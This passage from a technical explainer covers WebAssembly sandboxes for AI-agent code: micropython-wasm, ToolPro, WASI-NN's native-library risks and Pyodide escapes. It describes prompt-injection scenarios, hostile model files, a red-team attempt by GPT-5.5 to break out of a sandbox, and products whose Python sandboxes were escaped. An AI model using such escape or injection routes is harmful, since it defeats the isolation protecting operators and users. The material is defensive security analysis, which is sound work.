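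Wasmtime validates the interpreter's instructions, but does not examine the Python script, and puts one memory boundary around both. A hostile script that exploits a bug in the interpreter is still inside the sandbox, so the interpreter, a large C program, does not have to be trusted.

Willison chose MicroPython, a small version of Python 3 made for microcontrollers, after finding that Pyodide, a WebAssembly build of Python for browsers, doesn't support running inside a server-side Python application. The compiled interpreter takes up 362 KB. MicroPython differs somewhat from the Python that models usually write. According to the *micropython-wasm* page on PyPI, the public Python package index, `zlib` and the SHA-256 hash function are missing, so an ordinary script that uses them may fail.

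GPT-5.5 wrote most of the package. The part that lets Python code call the host is 78 lines of C. Willison, who is "by no means a C programmer", read those lines, had two models explain them and tested them heavily, reasoning that a fatal flaw in them could at worst make the WebAssembly code fail with an exception. This holds for the host, but inside the guest a faulty interpreter could also return a wrong answer that looks normal, because a stray write inside linear memory doesn't cause a trap.

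### Willison's requirements and what Wasmtime supplies

Willison wanted a sandbox that people could install along with an ordinary Python package. It had to limit memory and processor time, control access to files and the network, and let guest code call selected functions of the application. It also had to be well maintained and documented.

Wasmtime's Python package meets the first requirement because it comes precompiled for several platforms. WASI meets most of the file-access requirement. The application can give the guest read-only access to one folder, which the guest sees as `/input`. Willison also wanted to specify which files the code may write, but micropython-wasm doesn't support this yet.

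The package supplies no network functions. According to its PyPI page, anyone who adds them should write a narrow function such as `http_get(url)`, with a list of permitted addresses, a time limit and a maximum response size, and should never give untrusted code raw sockets.

An application can also register its own Python functions for the guest to call by name. Arguments and results are passed as JSON text, so the guest never holds a reference to a host object. If the function fails, the guest gets a Python exception that it can catch. But the function runs outside the sandbox with all the application's rights, so registering one can give the guest a lot of access. For example, a function that runs any database query it receives gives the guest access to the whole database, however strict the rules on files are.

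### Keeping variables between calls

The compiled interpreter has a single entry point, which starts Python, runs a script and shuts down. That suits one-off scripts, but an agent analysing a table may need to load the data in one step and use it in the next.

Willison's solution keeps one script running. The application starts the interpreter in a background thread and gives it a short loop to run. The loop calls a host function, `__session_next__()`, which does not return until there is new code to execute. When the model writes `x = 10`, the application puts that text in a queue, and the host function returns it. The loop executes the code, reports the outcome through a second host function, and calls `__session_next__()` again. Because the interpreter is still running, `x` is still in linear memory, and a later snippet `x += 5` makes it 15.

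The snippets in a session share one set of variables, so they are not isolated from each other. A hostile snippet could redefine a function that a later one relies on, so an application should not share a session between users. If a snippet traps, the interpreter stops and the application has to discard the session.

The package has a second type of session that keeps no interpreter running. It starts a fresh guest for each new snippet and first reruns all the earlier snippets that succeeded. Rerunning `x = 10` is harmless, but rerunning a call to a host function could send an email or place an order a second time. In an example on PyPI, a snippet calls the host function `record('once')`, and after the next snippet the host's list contains "once" twice.

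### Fuel, epochs and memory caps

Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways for a host to stop an endless loop, called fuel and epochs.

Fuel is a count of executed instructions. The host gives the guest a number of units, and the compiled code uses them up as it runs. According to Wasmtime's API documentation, most instructions use one unit, and a few that do little work themselves, such as `nop`, `drop`, `block` and `loop`, use none. When the fuel is gone, the guest traps. A host can also make the guest pause at regular intervals so that other work can run.

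The shortest endless loop in WebAssembly is a `loop` block containing one branch back to its start. Each branch uses one unit of fuel, so 10,000 units last for about 10,000 rounds. Wasmtime's test suite runs endless loops with this much fuel and checks that they end with an out-of-fuel trap. Monperrus, who built a coding agent that can execute only WebAssembly programs it has compiled itself, gave a compiled endless loop a billion units, and it ended with the message "all fuel consumed by WebAssembly".

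In micropython-wasm, the same loop takes two lines of Python:

```
while True:
    pass
```

With 50,000 units, this also ends in an error, but after far fewer rounds, because the interpreter executes many WebAssembly instructions for each round and its start-up draws on the same budget. This makes it hard to choose a number. Willison set the default at 20 million without being confident in it, while Monperrus uses 20 billion. (Willison's post also includes a one-line command meant to show a script running out of fuel. Its output, "guest exited with code 1", probably reports a syntax error instead, since Python doesn't allow `while` after a semicolon.)

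Fuel is deterministic, so a program given the same inputs and budget stops at the same instruction every time. Monperrus seems right to argue that this makes fuel better than a time limit, which may kill a healthy program on a busy machine and let a runaway one do a lot of work on an idle machine. Monperrus's claim that a fuel trap leaves "nothing half-applied" goes too far, because a trap doesn't undo changes the program has already made to files.

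A fuel budget doesn't cover all the work a guest causes. According to its documentation, Crabbox, a project that measures workloads in fuel, doesn't count compilation, processor cache effects, or time in host functions. The last exclusion matters most for agents, because a guest can use only a few units of fuel on a call that keeps the host's database busy for a minute.

Epochs are based on time. The host advances a counter at intervals, for example once a second from a separate thread, and gives the guest a deadline, such as three ticks from now. As it runs, the compiled code compares the counter with the deadline and traps if the deadline has passed. Wasmtime's developers measured a slowdown of around 10%, less than with fuel. But epochs are also less precise, because the same program may stop in a different place each time or even finish.

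An epoch check can stop a guest only while the guest's own code is running, not while the guest is waiting for a host function to return. A slow host function therefore needs its own time limit. micropython-wasm uses fuel and, unless the application turns it off, an epoch deadline.

Memory needs a separate cap. By default, Wasmtime lets a guest's memory grow to whatever maximum the module declares. A host can install a limiter, which Wasmtime calls whenever the guest tries to grow its memory. The examples for micropython-wasm set the cap at 16 MiB, or 256 WebAssembly pages. The cap applies only to linear memory, not to the compiled code, the runtime's own data or anything that host functions allocate, so a guest capped at 16 MiB can make its host use much more.

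### How far Willison trusts it

Willison is comfortable using micropython-wasm personally but doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk. The package's notes on PyPI describe it as "not a complete security boundary by itself" for high-risk production use. They suggest running each execution in a separate process with operating system limits, and putting those processes in containers. The interpreter comes from an experimental branch of MicroPython, and one step of its intended build process failed, so the notes recommend stress tests before anyone relies on it to run hostile code.

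Willison gave GPT-5.5 access to the sandbox through Datasette Agent and challenged it to break out, but it had not succeeded by June 2026. This is weak evidence that a skilled attacker or a stronger model would also fail. Most of the confidence in the sandbox has to come from Wasmtime, which many more people have tested.

In October 2026, Willison had Claude Opus 5.5 improve pwasm, a WebAssembly runtime written entirely in Python, until it too could run MicroPython. A similar interpreter can therefore run on either runtime under the same language rules, but Willison writes of pwasm, "I wouldn't trust this thing at all".

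### ToolPro: one program in place of many calls

Willison wanted to run arbitrary Python safely. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a system designed to make agents faster, which accepts a much narrower type of program.

To change the visibility of ten notes in a note-taking service, an agent normally makes ten calls over the network, and the model reads each result before deciding what to do next. With ToolPro, the model writes a short Rust program containing a loop and sends it to the service. The service compiles the program to WebAssembly, runs it in Wasmtime close to the data, and returns the result. This sandbox mainly protects the service's computer from a program written by a customer's model, whereas Willison's protects the application that uses the model.

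The program has no access to files or the network. It can affect the service only through a host function called CALL, which takes three arguments: the operation (an endpoint), its data, and a label. The label is WRITE if the operation changes the service's data and READ if it doesn't. The host checks the label against the one the service declared for that operation, so it catches a program that labels a deletion as READ, as long as the service correctly declared the deletion as WRITE.

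Models often write programs that don't compile or that crash. ToolPro first runs lightweight checks on the client, such as whether the program contains the required operations. The server then rewrites the program into a restricted form with ordinary loops and conditions but no threads, exceptions or unsafe memory operations. If compilation fails, the compiler's error messages guide a repair; if the program crashes, a record of the calls it had made is used instead. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent goes back to making one call at a time.

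Repairing a program creates the same problem as Willison's second type of session. If the program crashes after changing four of the ten notes, the repaired version starts over and changes those four again. Repeating the change may be harmless when it only sets a note's visibility, but it would be harmful if the program were creating orders.

ToolPro handles this with a log of completed writes. When the repaired program makes its first WRITE call, the host looks for the earliest unused entry with the same operation and data. It marks that entry as used and returns the saved result without contacting the service. The same happens for the next three notes. The fifth has no entry, so the host sends that call to the service and logs the result. Each entry counts only once per run, so a program that deliberately makes two identical writes still gets both. READ calls always run again. If the repaired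 program changes the data or order of writes already in the log, ToolPro abandons the replay and returns to single calls.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the service receives each completed write at most once. The guarantee does not cover a write whose answer is lost. If the service creates an order but the connection fails before the answer arrives, the log has no entry and a retry could create a second order. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise a repeated request, and ToolPro includes the key in the comparison when there is one.

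### What the experiments measured

Writing and compiling a program takes time, so ToolPro estimates whether it is worth it. For a task with *N* calls, the predicted saving is

(*N* − 1) × (*T*<sub>RTT</sub> + *T*<sub>DEC</sub>) − *T*<sub>BUILD</sub>,

where *T*<sub>RTT</sub> is the time for a message to reach the service and return, *T*<sub>DEC</sub> is the time the model takes to decide on a call, and *T*<sub>BUILD</sub> is the time to write, compile and if necessary repair the program. In one test that fetched ten users' notes, writing took 7.32 seconds and compiling took 5.43. With those figures, a program pays off once a round trip and a decision together take more than about 1.4 seconds.

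Liu and colleagues tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. Each application had one task that only read data and one that also changed it. Each task involved ten calls, with the client in Beijing and the server in Sydney. ToolPro was faster on all six tasks than an agent that decided on each call separately, and it cut the data the client sent, including its prompts to the model, by up to 85.3%.

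Four harder tasks involved branches and changes to several records. On the first three, which concerned customer orders, ToolPro cut average time from 30.16 to 17.91 seconds and raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.93. The fourth used two services and required the agent to upload five documents, sort them by content, create notes where necessary and clean up afterwards. ToolPro cut the time from 52.68 to 24.54 seconds, reduced client traffic by 96.1%, and raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.80. These accuracy figures are based on few runs. If the fourth task had the study's usual five runs, the baseline succeeded once and ToolPro four times. Liu and colleagues also designed the tasks to need loops and branches, which favours writing a program.

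The advantage of using a program depends on the round-trip time. In a test with eight calls and a 1-millisecond round trip, a version of ToolPro that made single calls took 14.50 seconds and the program version took 15.51. With a 2-second round trip, the single-call version took 30.50 seconds and the program version took 17.51. The full system chose between the two and stayed close to the faster one.

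WebAssembly contributes little to these savings. In the test that fetched ten users' notes, running the sandbox took 2.46 seconds, about 14% of the total, and this barely changed between five calls and twenty. The savings come from fewer messages and fewer decisions by the model, so another sandbox that can run a short program near the service would probably produce similar savings.

Replay also improved reliability. When Liu and colleagues switched it off for 15 runs of the order tasks, average time rose from 17.92 to 21.45 seconds, and three runs fell back to single calls, compared with none when replay was on. They don't report how many duplicate writes occurred, so the proof is the only evidence against duplicates.

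### What ToolPro's design does for security

Liu and colleagues ran no attacks on ToolPro, so its security can only be judged from its design. Like Wassette, ToolPro cannot stop a program from misusing the permissions it has been granted. One benchmark task changes the visibility of notes, and a model misled by prompt injection could write nearly the same program to make every private note public. CALL would forward each request with a correct WRITE label.

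The labels are meant to make retries safe and are unsuitable as security labels. A web search, for example, is a READ operation because it changes nothing, but the search text can reveal a password to whoever runs the search engine.

The design gives instructions hidden in tool results fewer chances to affect the agent, a security advantage that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. An agent making single calls reads each result before choosing the next call, so an instruction hidden in the third note can change what it does with the fourth. With ToolPro, the model writes the program before the service returns any notes, and the program's loop treats them as data. The hidden instruction reaches the model only when the final result comes back, or earlier if the program fails and the record used for repairs includes the text of the notes. However, a user who would have approved each call now has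 to judge a whole program, typically about 70 lines of Rust.

The server also runs the Rust compiler outside the sandbox, on code from an untrusted model. That code can make the compiler copy a file from the server into the program it is building, so the server has to confine the compiler too, or make sure that its rewriting step removes such instructions. The paper describes a limit on repair attempts but no fuel budget or memory cap. A public service would need both, because a program that compiles can still loop forever.

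### One function or many

micropython-wasm lets an application register as many host functions as it likes, while ToolPro has one. The difference is smaller than it looks. Underneath, MicroPython sends every call to a registered function through a single import, `host_call`, which takes a function name and some JSON. ToolPro's CALL takes an operation name, some data and a label. In both systems, the guest's power depends on what the host does with the name it receives.

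At that point, ToolPro's host also records calls, checks labels and returns saved results for writes that have already happened. It could also refuse an operation or ask the user. An application using micropython-wasm could add the same checks to its own bridge. A single function makes this easier, because no call to the service can bypass it.

The drawback is that the guest's imports reveal much less about what it can do than those of a WASI 0.2 component. A module that imports a general-purpose call function might use it to read a note or delete an account, and only the host's rules for that function determine which actions are allowed.

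The restricted program is easier to check than arbitrary Python and seems the better choice for a fixed set of web operations. It is a poor fit for data analysis, where a model may run a series of calculations, each based on the previous result. Each calculation would need several seconds of compilation in ToolPro, whereas a MicroPython session is already running.

Monperrus's agent falls between the two. It can write any Rust program, and each run lists the folders that the program may use. The log therefore records which folders each program could have changed. But the model chooses the folders, so this restriction limits a misled model only if separate software rejects folders outside the task, a check that Monperrus suggests.

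### A commercial version

Akamai, a company that runs a worldwide network of servers, sells a similar service called Agent Sandbox. Akamai says it runs agents "and the code they write" in a WebAssembly sandbox on Akamai Functions, its platform for short programs. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Akamai launches AI inference & agent sandbox tools* that the agent's code and the code it generates run in separate environments, and that the sandbox is an open-source component of Spin, the framework that wasmcp can also use.

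Akamai's *Quotas and limits* gives the limits for Akamai Functions as a whole. The standard tier allows 500 milliseconds of processor time, 20 MiB of memory and 15 seconds of total time, and the larger tier allows 1 second, 128 MiB and 30 seconds. Separate limits on processor time and total time let a program wait for a slow web request without letting it compute for that long. Customers can ask for higher limits. Akamai also commits to keeping the platform on one of the two latest versions of Wasmtime so that, unlike users of a package like micropython-wasm, customers don't have to update the runtime themselves.

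## WASI-NN: asking the host to run a neural network

The tools described so far spend most of their time waiting for a disk, a network or a language model. Some tools also need to run a neural network themselves, for instance to classify a photograph or transcribe a recording, which takes far more arithmetic. WASI-NN lets a guest leave this work to the host. The guest names or supplies a trained model and some input, the host runs the model in an ordinary native library, and the guest gets the result. The interface covers only inference, which means running an already trained model.

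WASI-NN isolates the program that calls the model but not the library that runs the model, and it places no limits on the model's output.

### Why inference leaves the sandbox

WebAssembly has to run on every common processor, so its instructions are limited to operations that all of them can perform. Bytecode Alliance's *Machine Learning in WebAssembly* gives this "lowest-common denominator" approach as the first reason for WASI-NN. WebAssembly's standard vector instructions process 128 bits at a time, or four 32-bit numbers, whereas some Intel processors can process sixteen. It also has no instructions for graphics chips, on which most large models run. According to WebAssembly's description of WASI-NN, inference without special hardware can be "several hundred times" slower. The description gives no measurements, and results from 2026 show that small models can be an exception.

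The other reason is convenience, since developers already have tools that train models and save them in formats such as ONNX, and fast libraries that run those files. Under WASI-NN, the guest passes the whole model file to the host unchanged. WebNN, a draft interface for browsers, instead lets a program build a network one operation at a time. The Bytecode Alliance decided against that design because the set of operations kept growing, by some accounts at 20% a year in TensorFlow alone.

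This choice weakens security. A runtime validates every instruction of a WebAssembly module before running it, but it treats a model file as just a series of bytes. Only the native library can interpret the file, so the library has to catch anything malicious in it.

### Graphs, tensors and execution contexts

The current WIT file, which the Bytecode Alliance keeps with Wasmtime's source code, defines three main kinds of object. A tensor is an array of numbers, represented by its dimensions, its element type and its data as plain bytes. A graph is a loaded model. An execution context is a session in which the guest runs that model.

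A guest can obtain a graph in two ways. The function `load` takes the model's bytes in one or more parts, the name of their format, and the device that should run the model: an ordinary processor, a graphics chip or a TPU (a chip designed for neural networks). The other function takes only a name:

`load-by-name: func(name: string) -> result<graph, error>`

The host decides which names exist and which models they refer to.

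The guest then creates an execution context from the graph and calls `compute` with a list of named input tensors. `compute` returns a list of output tensors, and the guest reads their bytes with `data`. If a step fails, the guest receives an error code such as `invalid-argument`, `too-large` or `timeout`, possibly with a message from the library. The graph, context and tensors stay in the host, and the guest holds only an index into its own table for each one, as it does for open files.

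The first version of WASI-NN was written for plain modules and passed data by address. The guest called `set_input` once for each input, then `compute`, then `get_output` with the address of a buffer for the result. The host had to read the inputs from linear memory and write the result back there. In a guide to implementing the proposal, the Bytecode Alliance calls this kind of buffer passing "tricky" and warns that misusing the helper code for it could make the host unsafe.

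*wasmtime / PR #8873 wasi-nn* (abrown, June 2024) moved Wasmtime's WASI-NN implementation to components but kept the first version for existing modules. With components, the runtime's general code for passing lists copies the data, so developers who connect a new inference library no longer have to handle guest addresses.

### Following one image to the library and back

Suppose a tool classifies colour photographs with a model that expects images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 602,112 bytes.

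WASI-NN does not decode or resize images, so the tool does this itself. This is good for security because image decoders process complicated, untrusted files, and here a decoding bug can damage only the guest. The resulting data takes up 602,112 bytes of linear memory, starting, for example, at address 1,000,000.

The tool creates a tensor with the dimensions 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, where the 1 means a single image. The runtime checks that the whole list lies inside linear memory. The list ends at address 1,602,111, so the check passes if the guest has 2 MiB, where the last valid address is 2,097,151. The runtime copies the bytes into the host's own memory and gives the guest a number that identifies the new tensor. The guest cannot change the host's copy.

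The WIT file requires the amount of data in a tensor to match its dimensions and element type. But when Wasmtime creates a host-side tensor, it stores the data, dimensions and element type without checking that they match.

The tool now calls `compute` with the tensor's number and the name of the model's input. The runtime checks that the number refers to a tensor in this guest's table. In the version for OpenVINO, Intel's inference library, Wasmtime creates a second tensor owned by the library and copies the data into it. If the lengths differ, the Rust code panics, which is Rust's way of stopping after a programming error, instead of returning the interface's `invalid-argument` code to the guest. The panic prevents the copy from overrunning the buffer, but an application that doesn't contain it could lose the thread or even the process running the guest.

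Wasmtime leaves OpenVINO to check whether the tensor suits the model. OpenVINO then runs the network as native code, with all the host process's privileges. None of WebAssembly's checks apply to the memory OpenVINO reads and writes.

When OpenVINO finishes, the host copies the output from the library. A model with 1,000 categories returns 1,000 scores, or 4,000 bytes. When the tool requests the data, the runtime reserves space in the tool's linear memory and copies the scores there. Wasmtime names the outputs "0", "1" and so on instead of using the model's names, so a tool that looks up an output by the model's name for it won't find it.

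An input can pass all these length checks and still be wrong. The developer yamt (2025) reported this problem in Wasmtime's own example in *wasmtime / issue #10867 crates/wasi-nn/examples/classific*. The model expected all the values for one colour, then all the values for the next, but the example's image file stored the three colours of each pixel together. Both arrangements take up 602,112 bytes. The program ran without an error and ranked category 885 first, with a score of 0.40. After yamt rearranged the same numbers, category 963 came first with 0.71, close to the result from OpenVINO's demonstration program. Another developer confirmed the mismatch and found that only one test, in a separate package, compared the model's results with the correct ones.

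### Flaws in the WASI-NN code

Kozuka (2025) found in *memory leak in wasi-nn* that Wasmtime kept every input tensor in host memory after `compute` finished. When the guest passed a tensor to `compute`, it lost the number it needed to release that tensor, and the host didn't release the tensor either. A tool that classified 1,000 photographs would have left about 602 MB in host memory. A cap on the guest's linear memory would not have prevented this, because the copies were in the host.

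The leak came from the move to WIT. Andrew Brown, who made that change, had not known that passing an object in WIT transfers ownership by default. Brown accepted Kozuka's diagnosis, and Kozuka submitted a fix on 17 September.

The WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR), a small runtime often used on embedded devices, had more worrying problems. In mid-2025, yamt fixed a series of them, listed by title in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bytecodealliance/wasm-micro-runtime issues and pull requests*. They included buffer overruns in `set_input`, missing checks on the type and dimensions of tensors, failure to reject invalid graphs and contexts, and mistakes about how long a context should exist. An overrun in this code is worse than a leak, which wastes the host's memory, because it may let data from the guest corrupt that memory. The mixed-up colours came to light because yamt had been testing WAMR with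 Wasmtime's image example.

None of these flaws appears to have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, and neither, it seems, does any other flaw in a runtime's WASI-NN code. The lack of entries is only weak evidence that the code is safe. Wasmtime places its WASI-NN support in the lowest of three tiers, "Not Production Ready", which doesn't require fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs). The project promises security releases only for the top tier, so a serious flaw in its WASI-NN code might never get a CVE.

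### A hostile model file

The inference libraries have a much longer public record. One of them is llama.cpp, a widely used C and C++ library for running language models. Both WAMR and WasmEdge, another runtime, can use it for WASI-NN.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33298*, a model file with crafted dimensions could make llama.cpp calculate a size that was far too small and then write past the end of its memory, which might have let an attacker run code. The developers fixed the flaw in build b7824. NVD's *CVE-2025-49847 Detail* describes an overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, fixed earlier, in b5662. Build b8146 corrected another error in reading model files, and Intruder notes that an earlier fix for a similar bug in the same source file had missed some areas. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reports ten more vulnerabilities that the security company Cyera found in 2026,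 in an audit that included the handling of model metadata.

These advisories concern llama.cpp itself, so a WebAssembly runtime is affected only if it includes a vulnerable build. If a guest can pass its own model file to such a build, the library reads that file in the host's process. A successful attack would escape the sandbox even if the runtime had compiled and executed the guest correctly.

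A malicious model can also leak data without running any code. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's inference library, had a flaw in its code for graphics hardware on Windows. According to a commit message shown by SemanticDiff, a malformed constant in a model could make the library read seven bytes past the end of a buffer and include them in the model's output. The fix adds a check on such constants. The leak is small, but if a guest used a library like this through WASI-NN, the runtime would return the leaked bytes as an ordinary result.

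### Hostile input to a trusted model

A host can avoid these attacks by using only trusted models, but the input may still come from an attacker. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model processes. Carefully written text alone could make the tokenizer write past the end of a buffer. The developers fixed the flaw in build b5721.

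When a guest sends a prompt to llama.cpp as text, the tokenizer runs outside the sandbox. An attack can succeed even if the guest isn't malicious, because the guest might pass on a web page or an email that an attacker wrote. The image tool is less exposed to attack, since the library receives a fixed-size array of numbers and has no text or file format to parse.

A host could reduce the risk by having the guest split the text into tokens and send only the token IDs. The tokenizer would then run inside the sandbox, and the host would only have to check that each ID was in the model's vocabulary. This requires an inference library that accepts token IDs as input.

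### Memory left on a shared device

If the model runs on a GPU, the image and the intermediate results also pass through the GPU's memory. The trusted computing base then includes the graphics driver and the GPU's isolation between programs. When Wasmtime erases linear memory, it doesn't erase copies on the GPU, and WASI-NN has no function to clear them.

Such leftovers have exposed data in practice, though not through WASI-NN. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw let one program read data that another had left in the chip's local memory, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user.

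WASI-NN lets the guest request a device when it loads a model from bytes, and the host can refuse with an error code. Wasmtime's OpenVINO code passes the requested device to the library without a policy check of its own. For tools that handle private data from different users, the safest choice is to run the model on the CPU or give each user a separate device. Running on the CPU still leaves copies of the data in the host's memory, which the library has to clear or keep away from other guests.

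### Computations that fuel does not count

Because `compute` is a host function, neither fuel nor an epoch deadline can stop it while the library is working. WASI-NN has a `timeout` error code, but `compute` has no argument for a time limit. Wasmtime's OpenVINO code calls the library and waits for it to finish. Loading a model can also take a long time, since OpenVINO compiles it before its first use.

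A host that needs a firm time limit can run the inference library in a separate process and end it when the time is up. This would also keep a memory bug in the library away from the host's main process, especially if the operating system gives the new process few permissions. The interface suits this arrangement because the host already copies the input and output. Wasmtime connects to an inference library through a few functions, which an application could implement by forwarding each call to another process. The processes would still share a graphics driver, and the host would still have to limit how many requests a guest could make.

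### Models the host chose and models the guest brought

With `load`, anyone who controls the guest controls a file that a large native library has to parse. `load-by-name` limits the guest's control to a short string. Wasmtime can load models from folders before the guest starts and keep them in a registry that maps each name to a model. The host can then review each file, record its digest and measure how much memory the model needs.

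The host can also keep the model's weights private, because a guest that loads the model by name receives only a number identifying it. The guest can still learn about the model by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs.

Named loading protects the host only if the operator chooses safe models. An operator who downloads a hostile model and adds it to the registry still runs the same vulnerable parser on it, only earlier. Named loading also doesn't protect against malicious input. If the host turns names into web addresses, a possibility the WIT file mentions, the guest could again be able to choose the model.

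Both functions belong to the same WIT interface, so a host that allows only named models has to make `load` fail. This looks possible in Wasmtime without changing the runtime. The function that prepares the registry returns the available libraries separately from the loaded models, so an application could probably give the guest the models but not the libraries it would need to load its own.

Loading models by name should be the default for agent tools written by strangers. A tool that needs an unusual model can prompt the user to install that model, just as it would request access to a folder. Loading from bytes makes more sense when the same developer supplies both the application and the guest, or when the inference library runs in its own restricted process.

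Neither method makes the model's answer trustworthy. A language model's output may carry a prompt injection, just as the notes tool's summary could. With WASI-NN, the component that calls the model runs inside the WebAssembly sandbox, but inference runs in a native library outside it. Hayride's *Sandboxing AI*, which introduces an agent platform that draws on WASI-NN, describes model inference as something developers can sandbox and deploy as WebAssembly components, but this description fits only the component that calls the model.

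### Running the whole network inside the guest

A developer can avoid the native library by compiling the inference code to WebAssembly and including the model in the guest. A hostile model file can then corrupt only the guest's linear memory. The runtime includes the arithmetic in its fuel count, and the memory cap covers the weights and the input. The trusted computing base is no larger than for any other guest. The model can still give a wrong or harmful answer.

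*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) timed a WebAssembly build of ONNX Runtime that Wasmtime had compiled to machine code in advance. Classifying the same small image, an MNIST handwritten digit, 5,000 times took about 2.7 seconds on average, or roughly half a millisecond per image, which an agent's user would not notice. The average total differed by only 2% between the two environments tested.

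The same paper explains one reason native code can be faster. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so adding three numbers in a different order may give a slightly different result. A native compiler can be allowed to reorder operations for speed, but WebAssembly's ordinary arithmetic must give the same result as the program's original order. The paper calls this a deliberate design choice, not runtime overhead. The distinction matters little to someone waiting for an answer, but reproducible results are useful for testing.

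Asking the host to run a small network can be slower than running it inside the guest. *Walma* (2026) uses image-recognition networks to look for signs of corruption in snapshots of a guest's memory. The table shows how long one check took with two well-known types of network.

| Where the network ran | ResNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the WebAssembly runtime | 5.3 ms | 7.5 ms |
| On a graphics chip | 27.1 ms | 23.1 ms |
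| On the processor, outside the runtime | 32.0 ms | 47.7 ms |

*Walma* attributes the result to the time spent moving data to the graphics card, which exceeded the time spent on inference. Each megabyte took 3.9 milliseconds to move outside the runtime and 0.6 inside it. At those rates, the 602,112-byte image would take about 2.3 milliseconds outside and 0.4 inside. Data transfer can't be the full explanation, however, because the version on the ordinary processor was even slower and didn't use the card. The figures therefore show that reaching an inference library can take more time than the library saves, not that WebAssembly does arithmetic faster than native code.

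The warning about very large slowdowns is much more plausible for large models. A guest with ordinary 32-bit memory can have at most 4 GiB, while a language model with seven billion parameters needs 14 GB if each parameter takes two bytes. A 64-bit memory could hold the model, but address checks would be slower and the guest still couldn't use a graphics chip directly.

A complete inference library may not fit on a very small device. *TinyContainer* (2026) compares three arrangements for microcontrollers. WASI-NN can run many types of model but needs a full library on the device. A model compiled into the guest needs no inference code in the host, but it runs slowly unless the device can use machine code compiled in advance. *TinyContainer* proposes a third arrangement, installing the code for particular models on the host, which is light and fast even when the runtime interprets the guest.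 The guest can then use only the types of model already on the device. For security, this is close to loading by name, with less native code to trust.

Another WASI proposal, for WebGPU, would let guests use a graphics chip for general computing. WASI.dev lists it at phase 2. A guest could then keep the model parser and most of the inference code in the sandbox and send only the heavy arithmetic to the chip. The host would still have to trust the WebGPU code and the driver, which are both large and complicated.

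Until that is practical, a tool with a small model should usually run the model inside the guest, where isolation is stronger and inference may be faster. A tool that needs a large model does better with a named model and a library running in a separate process.

### Which runtimes support it

The WASI-NN proposal dates back to at least May 2020, when its developers created its repository (WebAssembly, *wasi-nn*, 2020). It is still at phase 2, in which developers build prototypes and tests, and it is not part of the WASI 0.2 or 0.3 releases. In May 2025, Birch (*WebAssembly Machine Learning Group*, 2025) described it as "very close to moving to stage 3" and tried to restart the group's meetings. By September the group had been dormant for a couple of months, though Birch expected its work to continue.

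Three runtimes support some version of the interface:

| Runtime | Version of WASI-NN | Inference libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime | First and current | OpenVINO, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch, and WinML on Windows |
| WasmEdge | First | OpenVINO, PyTorch, TensorFlow Lite and llama.cpp on Linux with x86-64 processors; llama.cpp elsewhere |
| WAMR | First | OpenVINO, TensorFlow Lite and llama.cpp |

Wasmtime includes each neural-network library only if someone selects it when building the runtime. Version 27 added PyTorch support, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 27.0*. WasmEdge's *WebAssembly Proposals* lists the runtime's component support as "Loader only", so WasmEdge can't run a guest that uses the current WIT interface. A developer proposed adding ONNX Runtime to WAMR in mid-2025.

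The proposal needs at least two complete, independent implementations, and of these three runtimes only Wasmtime implements the current version. The Rust package for writing guests, documented in Docs.rs' *wasi-nn bindings for Rust*, is marked experimental and also follows the first version. To run one guest on all three runtimes, a developer therefore has to use the first version, in which the host's code works directly with guest addresses. The developer also has to check that each host has a library for the chosen model format.

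## Pyodide: seven products whose Python sandbox did not hold

Pyodide comes with a large set of host functions, whereas WASI-NN adds a single service that a host can choose to offer its guests. Pyodide is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly, with a layer of JavaScript that connects the interpreter to the program running it. It is much more complete than MicroPython and supports popular packages such as NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. An application can start it with a couple of lines of JavaScript.

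This makes Pyodide attractive for running code that a model has written. Hood Chatham, who maintains Pyodide, told Python's core developers that many language-model projects use it to "run the nonsense that AI spits out, safely" (Python Software Foundation, *The Python Language Summit 2025*, 2025). In August 2026, Tokarev and Pearl, two researchers at the security company Cyera, described in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* how Python code in seven products could get out of Pyodide and use the functions of the program around it.

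### The layers from Python down to the operating system

A Python program in Pyodide runs inside the CPython interpreter, which is the WebAssembly guest. CPython is a C program that relies on an operating system for files, clocks and processes. Emscripten, the compiler that Pyodide's developers use, supplies JavaScript substitutes for these. Python Enhancement Proposals, the Python project's design documents, describe the result as a pair of files, one of WebAssembly and one of JavaScript.

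The JavaScript layer runs on a JavaScript runtime, which can be a web browser, or Node.js or Deno, which run JavaScript outside a browser. The runtime also contains the engine that executes the WebAssembly. The bottom layer is an ordinary operating-system process, perhaps in a container, with whatever files, passwords and network connections the operator has given it.

Many of Emscripten's substitutes are harmless. For example, when a Python program opens a file, the JavaScript layer normally looks in an imitation file system that exists only in memory, so the program can delete everything there without touching the disk. But some functions have the JavaScript runtime execute text as code, and others can start operating-system commands if the runtime lets them. Emscripten includes such functions by default, which is reasonable in a tool for porting ordinary C programs, whose authors may want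 them.

The seven products restricted Python code at different layers. The table lists each product's main restriction, the flaws that received a CVE, and their severity on the ten-point CVSS scale.

| Product | Host | Main restriction | CVE and severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Node.js | List of forbidden features | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to a separate runner |
| Grist | Node.js | Python and JavaScript features hidden from formulas | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno |
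| Terrarium | Node.js | Limited set of JavaScript objects, plus a container | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived the project without a fix |
| smolagents | Deno | Deno's permissions | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed the Pyodide option |
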